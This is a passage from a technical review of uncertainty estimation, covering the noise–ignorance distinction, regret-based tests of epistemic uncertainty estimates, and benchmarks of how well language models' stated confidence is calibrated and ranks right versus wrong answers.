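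The theoretical defence of Bayesian methods is that the posterior concentrates on the truth as the data grow, provided the true process is among the candidate models and the computation is exact. Ahdritz and colleagues object that developers often can't check the first condition or meet the second with large networks. Making the model class as broad as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a more flexible class raises the estimated ignorance for the same data. Bengs and colleagues conclude that ignorance has no "ground truth" in the way that noise does. That seems right for a learner's beliefs, but the variance of the true chances among cases with the same prediction does have a true value, which repeated labels can measure. Where a team can collect such labels, it can use them to check a Bayesian model or an ensemble without trusting its assumptions.

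### Whether the distinction is coherent

Some researchers doubt that "noise" and "ignorance" refer to two definite things. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions directly contradict each other. *Position* (2025), which criticises using the distinction for language-model agents, describes three approaches to ignorance: disagreement among the plausible models, the number of models that remain plausible, and how well the training data support the prediction.

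The first two can rank the same pair of cases in opposite orders. For example, one distribution may be split equally between chances of 0 and 1, while another is flat over all chances from 0 to 1. By a count of plausible models, the flat distribution represents the greatest possible ignorance because it rules nothing out, while the other leaves only two chances. By the entropy decomposition, the flat distribution represents less ignorance. Its average entropy is 0.5, so its ignorance is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193, compared with 0.693 for "0 or 1". Both rankings are correct, because the count measures how many chances remain plausible and the decomposition measures how much the outcome depends on which chance is true.

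*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that ignorance can't always be both the mutual information in the entropy decomposition and the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. In an invented example, a hospital ward codes half its records 1 and half 0, and a clinic doesn't know which code means "cast" and which means "no cast". The clinic's uncertainty about a patient coded 1 is 0.693 nats, all of it mutual information rather than noise. More records in the same code wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but asking the ward what the codes mean would remove it.

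The usual reply is that both terms are relative to a set-up, as in the earthquake example. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise ties it to the chosen class of models.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but only for a particular set-up. Once a clinic has fixed the inputs, the class of models and the ways it can gather data, it can say without contradiction which uncertainty is noise and which more data could remove. As the ward example shows, it has to specify what kind of data "more data" means. A report that a model's uncertainty is "30 percent epistemic" means little without these details.

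*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticises the many uses of the two terms and proposes starting from a decision and its loss, with uncertainty defined as the expected loss of the best available action. Paplhám and colleagues connect this view to the standard formulas. For a Bayesian predictor, the mutual information equals the expected regret in log loss under the predictor's own posterior, and the variance of its candidate probabilities equals the expected regret in squared loss. In the clinic example, the mutual information of 0.368 is the amount by which a doctor who uses 0.5 should expect to reduce log loss by learning whether the true chance is 0.9 or 0.1.

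That gives the number a definite meaning, though its accuracy still depends on the posterior. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that such quantities can be poor estimates of what researchers take them to measure and still be useful for deciding which data to collect. For that purpose, the clinic only needs the values to be higher for scans where the model would learn more from a label, even if the individual values are wrong.

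## Testing estimates of epistemic uncertainty

A model's estimates of its own ignorance are harder to check than its probabilities. The clinic eventually learns whether each patient needed a cast, but it has no record of how far the model's probability was from that patient's true chance. Researchers therefore usually test the estimates indirectly, on tasks that good estimates should help with. Common tasks are spotting unfamiliar inputs, choosing which data to label, and selective prediction.

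### The best score for each task

For any scan, let A be the expected loss of someone who knows the true chance, and T the expected loss of the model. The difference, E = T − A, is the model's regret on that scan. Its size depends on the loss. If the true chance is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 in log loss and 0.35² = 0.12 in squared loss. If the loss counts only wrong yes-or-no answers, the regret is zero, because a prediction of 0.55 still leads to the best answer, "yes".

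Paplhám and colleagues set out which score would solve each task best for someone who knew all the true probabilities.

| Task | Best score for a case |
|---|---|
| Spot unfamiliar inputs | How common such inputs are among unfamiliar cases, divided by how common they are in the training data |
| Choose the next case to label | How much its label would lower the retrained model's average loss over all cases |
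| Selective prediction | T, the model's expected loss on the case |
| Avoid regret | E, the part of that loss a perfect predictor would not have |

The score for unfamiliar inputs does not depend on the model's predictions. Suppose one kind of scan makes up 1 percent of the training data and 20 percent of the scans from a new hospital. Its score is 20, even if the model predicts those scans perfectly. More training data with the same mix of scans would reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty but leave the score at 20.

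In active learning, which means choosing which data to label, the value of a label depends on how much it would reduce the model's average loss over the whole population. A model may be badly wrong about a fracture that one patient in 100,000 has, but labeling that fracture would hardly change the average. Calculating the expected reduction takes too much computation for a neural network, since it requires a new model for every candidate scan and every possible label. A common replacement is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, which measures how much one label is expected to reduce a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its parameters. It works less well for batches, because the highest-scoring scans may all provide the same information.

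A score that is perfect for one task can be nearly useless for another. Paplhám and colleagues compared the scores on an artificial problem with one input and known probabilities. One region had a rapidly varying function and little noise, one had few training points, and one was very noisy. For each task, they marked the 20 percent of inputs with the highest score, counting two versions of active learning separately. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of inputs marked for either task that were marked for both. Selective prediction had an overlap of 0.26 with regret and at most 0.01 with any remaining task, and no other pair exceeded 0.35.

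### Limiting both risk and regret

Selective prediction and avoiding regret both involve rejecting cases, but for different reasons. If the outcome for a scan is as random as a coin flip, a doctor who looks at the same image can't predict it better than a well-informed model. Rejecting that scan lowers the model's error rate without making use of the doctor's knowledge. A clinic might want to limit the average loss on accepted scans and also the average regret, while accepting as many scans as possible.

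Paplhám and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, the best rule for this goal rejects scans with a high value of

(1 − λ) × A + λ × E,

where λ is between ½ and 1 and depends on the two limits. The proof puts a price on each limit. Accepting a scan uses up some of the allowed loss, at a cost of a × (A + E), and some of the allowed regret, at a cost of b × E. The total is

a × A + (a + b) × E,

and the best rule accepts every scan whose total is below some cut-off. Dividing by the sum of the two weights gives the formula. Ignorance never gets less weight than noise, because it counts toward both limits. If only the limit on loss matters, b is zero, the weights are equal, and the rule is ordinary selective prediction. If only the limit on regret matters, a is zero and noise drops out.

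Suppose we score predictions on two scans by log loss. The first patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast and the model predicts 0.5, so the aleatoric part of the loss is A = 0.69 and the epistemic part is E = 0. The second patient certainly needs a cast and the model predicts 0.55, so A = 0 and E = 0.60. Selective prediction rejects the first scan before the second, because 0.69 is larger than 0.60. The rule reverses this order once λ exceeds about 0.54.

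The theorem is about the true values of A and E. A model has only estimates of them, and the same formula can work badly with bad estimates.

### Fourteen methods on data with repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues measured regret directly by using images that many people had labelled and treating the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. They tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, on eight datasets from the DCIC collection, which includes plankton and tree species, and on APPA-REAL, where people guessed the ages of faces.

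The table shows five of the methods on CIFAR-10H, each ranking the images by its own estimate of ignorance. DDU measures how unusual an image's internal features are compared with the training data. SWAG samples networks from around the end of a training run. NatPN builds a second-order prediction from the density of the training data near the input. The last two columns show the log loss and the regret among accepted images, averaged over all acceptance rates and scaled so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one.

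| Method | Spotting unfamiliar images, AUROC | Accuracy while choosing data | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5th) | 80.7% (3rd) | 0.058 (1st) | 0.153 (1st) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11th) | 79.8% (4th) | 0.288 (2nd) | 0.246 (2nd) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2nd) | 67.3% (13th) | 0.479 (5th) | 0.438 (5th) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1st) | 83.1% (1st) | 0.495 (7th) | 0.478 (8th) |
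| NatPN | 0.256 (14th) | 72.5% (11th) | 1.716 (14th) | 1.858 (14th) |

A team that judged the methods by how well they spot unfamiliar images would choose the ensemble or DDU, but DDU is next to last at choosing data. On the DCIC datasets, where the comparison included a fifteenth method, DDU was the best on average at spotting unfamiliar images but fourteenth at identifying regret.

The evidential network came first after scaling, which removes the size of the errors and leaves only their order. A model can therefore score well if its uncertainty is highest where it is wrong, even if it is wrong a lot. Before scaling, the evidential network had the worst regret of the fourteen methods, 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the ensemble. Its rank also fell from first to thirteenth when the researchers replaced log loss with the Brier score.

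The next table gives the correlation between the methods' rankings on different tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In cells with two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and the second is for images that are very different from it.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
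| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret and unfamiliar inputs | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64, 0.47 |
| Regret and choosing data | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Unfamiliar inputs and choosing data | 0.34, 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21, 0.31 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero, so the small differences between the low numbers mean little. The contrast with the first row is much clearer, since repeating the regret test with newly trained networks gives nearly the same ranking, but changing the task usually doesn't. The DCIC medians exclude three datasets where even the repeated regret test gave unstable rankings.

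Selective prediction agreed with the regret test because, in most of these datasets, the images with the highest total loss also had the highest regret. When the researchers trained networks on each image's full label proportions instead of a single label, the networks made fewer avoidable errors, and more of the remaining loss was noise. On Treeversity#6, one of the tree datasets, the correlation between the two tests' rankings then fell to 0.25, although two runs of the regret test still agreed at 0.82. Selective prediction is therefore least reliable as a test of ignorance for models whose predictions are already close to the true probabilities.

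The researchers also tried choosing data by the true regret, which is unavailable to real methods. On the seven DCIC datasets large enough for the test, this did about as well as random choice when the networks were trained on the shares of labels for each image. When they were trained on one label per image, it did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets. Standard scores computed from the same network, such as the entropy of its predictions, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, the true regret beat random choice, but most methods' own estimates did better still. A method that estimated epistemic uncertainty perfectly could therefore fail a test based on active learning.

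### Are the two estimates separate?

Another kind of test checks whether a method's estimate of ignorance differs from its estimate of noise. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce second-order predictions, which the researchers split into noise and ignorance with the entropy decomposition. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Images with a high estimate of one usually had a high estimate of the other, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods separated the two.

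Some correlation between ambiguity and ignorance is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has less practice with them and should be more ignorant about them. The correlation between disagreement among human labellers and the models' estimates of ignorance, used as an estimate of this unavoidable part, was at most 0.45.

Paplhám and colleagues object that the true components can be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between true noise and true regret was 0.87, so estimates with a correlation of 0.9 might be accurate. On the DCIC datasets, the true correlation was at most 0.62 for networks trained on the shares of labels. The objection weakens the CIFAR-10 result more than the ImageNet one, where the unavoidable correlation seems smaller. But the 0.45 figure relies on the models' own estimates of ignorance, whose accuracy is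 in question, and neither group measured the true regret on ImageNet.

Correlation is a poor test. Paplhám and colleagues instead measured how close the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates comes to the best possible trade-offs between the share of cases accepted, the loss and the regret. Again, 0 is the best possible score and 1 is a random ordering. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network had the best score, 0.064, compared with a median of 0.27, although its two estimates had a correlation of 0.999. NatPN's estimates had a correlation of −0.63, which would look like excellent separation, but its estimate of ignorance ordered the images worse than chance.

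Two scores can also have a low correlation simply because they measure unrelated things. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and found a correlation of only 0.15. They consider such pairs a promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity and lost its advantage at the next level. It did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on ordinary photographs.

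Results with the newer measure still support the earlier benchmark's pessimism. Separate estimates of noise and ignorance could have helped on two DCIC datasets where the true loss and the regret ordered the images differently. But combining them brought the median method only 4 percent closer to the best trade-offs on one dataset, and 9 percent on the other, than its best single estimate did. Most other datasets can't be used to test whether separate estimates help, because one good score would be nearly optimal for every trade-off.

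### Errors that all the models share

Most methods estimate ignorance from disagreement among models, so they miss any error the models share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman examine this problem in another *Position* paper (2025). If many networks were trained on different possible datasets, the gap between their average prediction and the truth would be bias, and their spread around that average would be variance. Regret includes both, but a second-order prediction shows only the spread.

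Jiménez and colleagues stress that bias also occurs when the networks could in principle represent the truth, not only when they can't tell type P from type Q. Training on limited data requires some form of regularisation, which discourages complicated functions and so biases all the networks in the same direction.

The estimate of noise then includes the bias. Suppose a network predicts healing time and also learns how widely the outcomes vary around its predictions. If the true variance is 1 and the prediction is 2 weeks too high, the average squared error is 1 + 2² = 5. The network learns 5 as the variance of the noise, although 4 of that comes from the bias.

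Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial function that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their ensemble missed the oscillations, and on the left it estimated considerable noise and low epistemic uncertainty. It should have estimated little noise and high epistemic uncertainty there.

Ensembles also miss part of the variance. The members usually train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, so their disagreement doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients. To measure this, the researchers drew 20 datasets from the artificial process and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all of these networks was larger than the ensemble's estimate, which matched only the variance due to random training. The other methods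 they tested also underestimated the full variance, including ensembles whose members each train on a resampled version of the data.

They recommend that users check for bias separately on held-out data and treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound. Treating the estimate as a lower bound is sensible but not always correct, because a broad prior can make it too high.

Regret measured with repeated labels includes the bias, because it compares the model's predictions with the share of labellers who chose each class, rather than with other models' predictions. It can't separate error due to bias from error due to variance, but a clinic that only wants to know how wrong its model is doesn't need to separate them.

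### Hoarau's epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a test that needs only one label per case. Write F for a second-order prediction. A model is epistemically calibrated if, for every F that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | prediction = F) = mean of F.

Ordinary calibration tests group all cases with the same mean prediction, while Hoarau's test separates those whose predicted distributions differ. Suppose a model gives half its scans a probability of exactly 0.5 and the other half a probability that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the frequency of needing a cast is 0.3 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. The mean prediction is 0.5 for every scan and half of all patients need a cast, so the model passes the ordinary test, but it fails Hoarau's test in both groups. This failure is useful to know about because the clinic could improve the predictions by taking the spread into account. Hoarau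 proves that if a model passes, its spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides.

Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Let f be the frequency of the event among cases with second-order prediction F, and draw a probability q at random from F. The model is epistemically calibrated if the average of (f − q)² equals the variance of F. The expected epistemic calibration error is the average absolute difference between these two quantities across bins of cases with similar second-order predictions.

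In this form the condition seems to test whether the stated ignorance has the right size. But the average squared distance from f to a random draw splits into two parts:

average of (f − q)² = (f − mean of F)² + variance of F.

For cases with the same F, subtracting the variance leaves an error of (f − mean of F)², the squared gap between the frequency f and the mean prediction.

In the coin-flip world, every scan has a true chance of 0.5. A model could predict for every scan that this chance is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The mean of that prediction is 0.5, which matches the frequency. Both possible values are 0.5 away from the frequency, so the average squared distance is 0.25, which equals the variance of the prediction. The error is therefore zero and the model passes, even though it attributes all the uncertainty to lack of knowledge when all of it comes from noise.

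A model that makes the opposite mistake also passes. If Model A's prediction is stated as "0.5 for certain", its variance is zero and its mean matches the frequency. Its error is therefore zero, even though its prediction is 0.4 away from the true chance on every scan. Higher-order calibration rejects both models because it compares the whole predicted distribution with the spread of the true chances.

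The variance in Hoarau's condition describes how wrong a single probability drawn at random from F would be. That would matter to a clinic that picked one member of an ensemble at random for each patient. But most users act on the average prediction, and for them "epistemic calibration" is a misleading name for a finer version of ordinary calibration.

The experiments fit this reading. With a random forest on two overlapping clouds of points, the error fell from 0.07 with 10 training cases to 0.007 with more than 50, and it rose as Hoarau added noise to the training inputs. Hoarau then divided CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not". Networks with randomly disabled connections or units did best, with errors of 0.01 or less, and random forests had errors of about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had an error of 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on trucks. Its ordinary calibration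 error was also much higher on trucks, at 0.19, compared with at most 0.02 on the other tasks. None of these results shows whether the methods estimated the right amount of epistemic uncertainty.

The test also needs a lot of data, since the bins have to separate whole distributions instead of single numbers. In one simulation with 10,000 test cases, about 200 bins gave a good estimate, and more bins left too few cases in each.

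### Choosing a test

If the clinic can get two independent labels per scan, it can measure regret itself. For a scan with predicted probability p and labels Y₁ and Y₂, the product

(p − Y₁) × (p − Y₂)

averages (p − t)², the squared distance from the true chance t, because the chance variations in the two labels are independent and cancel on average. For a type P scan and model A, both labels are 1 with probability 0.81, they differ with probability 0.18, and both are 0 with probability 0.01. The average is 0.25 × 0.81 − 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.16, which is 0.4².

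The clinic can then sort its test scans by the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty, divide them into groups of at least 100, and average the product in each group. If the averages rise with the estimates, the estimates identify avoidable error. If each average also matches the average variance of the second-order predictions in its group, the estimates are about the right size. Both models that passed Hoarau's test would fail this test. Model A gives a variance of zero where the clinic would measure 0.16, and the model in the coin-flip world gives 0.25 where the clinic would measure zero.

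After such a test, the clinic can say how well the model estimates its own errors on scans like those tested. These errors are measured by squared loss against the doctors' shared opinion, not against how patients recover.

With one label per scan, the clinic should test the decision it actually wants to make:

| Purpose | Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pass doubtful scans to a doctor | Error rate among accepted scans at the planned acceptance rate | The score selects scans well; its doubt may be noise or ignorance |
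| Choose scans to label | Retrain with the chosen scans and, separately, with the same number of random ones | The score saves labels for this model and training method |
| Spot unfamiliar scans | AUROC on scans from other hospitals or machines that played no part in tuning | The score detects those kinds of change |

Published rankings of methods are a weak substitute for these tests because they can differ between datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked methods on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for thirteen tasks, and on nine of them the two rankings had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

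The clinic can add two checks that also need only one label per case. Hoarau's test can show that the spread contains unused information, and the decision-tree method can show that cases with the same prediction have different true chances. The clinic can also retrain the model on separate parts of its data to see whether the predictions vary more than the model's stated ignorance implies. A bad result on any of these checks is a reason to distrust the estimates. Even if all the results are good, the clinic could still be in either the coin-flip world or the clear-cut one, so it shouldn't report what share of the model's uncertainty is ignorance.

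## Testing the confidence of language models

A language model's confidence in an answer is a prediction of whether that answer is correct. To test it, a tester asks many questions, records a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer, marks the answers right or wrong, and computes ECE and AUROC as for any yes-or-no outcome. A language model like model A gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. One like model C gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but its confidence levels don't match how often the answers are correct.

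### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of about 0.65. Longer answers score lower because they have more tokens, so testers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Both scores measure how likely the wording is, so a model that splits its probability between "NYC" and "New York" may give each a low score even if it assigns no probability to any other city.

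In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measure a model's confidence on open-ended questions by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct, yes or no. The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

Some commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so testers ask them to state their confidence as a percentage, called verbalised confidence. The models tend to give a few round numbers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study where three values made up more than 78 percent of the responses on a scale from 0 to 100.

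Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. Generating ten answers instead of one takes a lot of computation for models that write long chains of reasoning. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an answer is correct from the network's internal activations.

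### Marking free-form answers

Free-form answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Marking errors can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. If the marker rejects 15 of the correct answers, the recorded accuracy falls to 45 percent and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. Rejecting correct high-confidence answers also lowers the AUROC of a model that ranks its answers well.

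Cacioli compared an automatic marker with 1,200 human judgements. The marker accepted an answer if it was identical or nearly identical to a reference answer. It rejected 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, because it failed to recognise the right name inside a longer sentence and some models wrote longer sentences than others. Many researchers use a second language model as the marker, which can recognise a right answer in a long sentence but may have its own biases, as Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration Is Not Enough*.

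### Low calibration error from a constant

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to answer maths problems and state its confidence. One version had to state its confidence before reasoning. On new maths problems its ECE was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, hardly better than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have scored by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy, 0.828.

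The same model's results on other questions suggest which constant it had learned.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (BigMathDigits) | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.805 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.804 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.804 |
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.805 |

The last column is the accuracy minus the ECE for maths and the accuracy plus the ECE for the other sets. This equals the average confidence if the model is slightly underconfident on maths and overconfident elsewhere. The near-identical values are strong evidence that the model gave a confidence of about 0.8 whatever the question. That was close to its accuracy on the maths problems, which resembled its training data, but on SimpleQA 95 percent of its answers were wrong.

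Finlay and colleagues' own method has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. It trains the first number to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to match whether the particular answer is right. On the maths problems, the second number had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797. ECE alone would hardly have distinguished this model from the one with the constant. On SimpleQA, its ECE was still 0.399.

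### Why confidence stays at a few values

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain how training can produce this kind of result. They sampled ten answers per question from three models, including Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. All three models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether the answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5.

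They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence,

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard maths problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

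The reward itself is sound, since the second term is a Brier penalty and so favours the true probability. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that the model actually samples. Let π be the probability that the model states a certain confidence value. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward this value is

π × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

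Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of answering a hard question correctly and can state a confidence of only 0.9 or 0.2. The expected Brier penalty is 0.65 for 0.9 and 0.16 for 0.2. The push toward 0.2 is the share of samples that state 0.2, multiplied by the difference between the average penalty and the penalty for 0.2. If the model states the two values equally often, the push is 0.5 × (0.405 − 0.16) = 0.12. If it states 0.9 in 99 percent of its samples, the push is 0.01 × (0.645 − 0.16) = 0.005, about 25 times weaker, although the model has more to correct. Training can still reduce the ECE by moving probability among the common values until the average confidence is about right, and the model can achieve this without telling right answers from wrong ones.

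Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40 percent of the time, the target is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the targets match the success rate while still separating right answers from wrong ones. Because 61 percent of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the stage uses the same number of examples for each target value. It trains the model to imitate the reasoning only in the right answers.

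The table gives averages over eight sets of maths problems, like those in training, and eight sets of other questions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Calibration reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

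The reward had a larger effect than the training run suggested, since the AUROC on the test sets was well above the original model's. Finlay and colleagues' constant is therefore a clearer example of calibration without information. CalibSFT alone is another partial example on the unfamiliar questions, where it nearly halved the ECE while the AUROC fell.

Wang and colleagues also tried CalibSFT with four other kinds of calibration reward, and it improved both measures every time, though sometimes by very different amounts. With one of these rewards, the ECE on unfamiliar questions dropped from 0.480 to 0.174, but the AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.630. After both stages, all five versions still had an ECE of at least 0.17 on those questions.

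### Good ranking with the wrong numbers

Open models are often informative but miscalibrated. Xie and colleagues tested five of them on seven tasks, taking confidence from token probabilities or the yes-or-no question. On TriviaQA, Gemma3 4B had an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411. Its accuracy was 53 percent, so the ECE would have been about 0.47 if the model had given every answer a confidence of 1. Almost all its confidences must have been far too high, but right answers still tended to get higher confidences than wrong ones.

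Xie and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. Suppose one answer to a type of question is right 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A model trained to imitate examples should give the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but a model trained on rewards gets the most reward by always giving the first answer, so training pushes that answer's probability toward 1. In their experiment, another round of imitation training lowered Qwen3-4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data came from the same seven tasks as the test, so the result does not show how well the improvement carries over to new tasks.

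Xia, Ulmer and colleagues compared ten ways of estimating confidence and found some that were well calibrated but uninformative and others that were informative but miscalibrated. The table shows averages over eleven models for two of these methods. One estimates confidence from token probabilities, adjusted for the most likely tokens, and the other computes a score from the network's attention layers.

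| Method | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted token probability | Science (SciQ) | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attention score | Science (SciQ) | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted token probability | Facts about entities (PopQA) | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Attention score | Facts about entities (PopQA) | 0.05 | 0.61 |

A team choosing by ECE would pick the attention score both times, much as a clinic choosing by ECE would pick model A over model C.

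Most of the models in these comparisons are small, but Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, tested two larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage before attempting each question and again after seeing its own answer.

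| | ECE before | AUROC before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.194 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.719 | 0.315 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.679 | 0.286 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.108 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.767 | 0.472 | 0.695 |

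Kale concludes that confidence is generally better after a model answers than before. The clearest support comes from maths, where Claude's confidence was useless for ranking its answers beforehand and fairly good afterwards. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's ECE and AUROC both got worse. GPT-5.4's ECE on the same puzzles fell by 0.2 while its AUROC barely changed, so its confidence came closer to its accuracy but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 95 percent margins on the AUROCs are about 0.05 to 0.09, so several of the smaller changes are uncertain.

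Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, looked for a conflict between AUROC and ECE in high-stakes subjects. They collected 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models to questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning, then trained more than ten kinds of classifier to predict which answers were right. A classifier that used the full reasoning text had the best AUROC, 0.672, with an ECE of 0.160. A version that also accounted for the separate steps had the best ECE, 0.148, with an AUROC of 0.670.

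Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this a persistent trade-off. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, because the two AUROCs differ by only 0.002, while each varies by 0.03 or more between reasoning models. The low AUROCs are more worrying, since none of the trained classifiers exceeded 0.672. The models' stated confidence did worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy hardly rose with confidence for almost all methods.

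### Metacognitive sensitivity and metacognitive calibration

Psychologists have long asked people to make a judgement and then rate their confidence in it. They use "metacognitive sensitivity" for the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and "metacognitive calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a person who is always 100 percent confident when right and 99 percent confident when wrong. This person has perfect sensitivity, because anyone who noticed the pattern could identify every error, but terrible calibration, because every answer given with 99 percent confidence is wrong.

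AUROC measures metacognitive sensitivity, but it also depends on how well someone does the original task. If a sentence gives clear evidence about the right label, the same evidence helps in judging whether the chosen label is right. Psychologists therefore compare two quantities. The first, d′, measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If a model labels 84 percent of positive reviews and 16 percent of negative ones as positive, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. The second quantity, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that the ratings use only part of the information that went into the answers.

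Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but never as good as it could have been. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks while the ratio did not, which suggests that the differences in AUROC came from task difficulty. Mistral had a lower AUROC on the speech task than DeepSeek had on the sentiment task, but a higher ratio, so the two measures ranked the models differently in that comparison.

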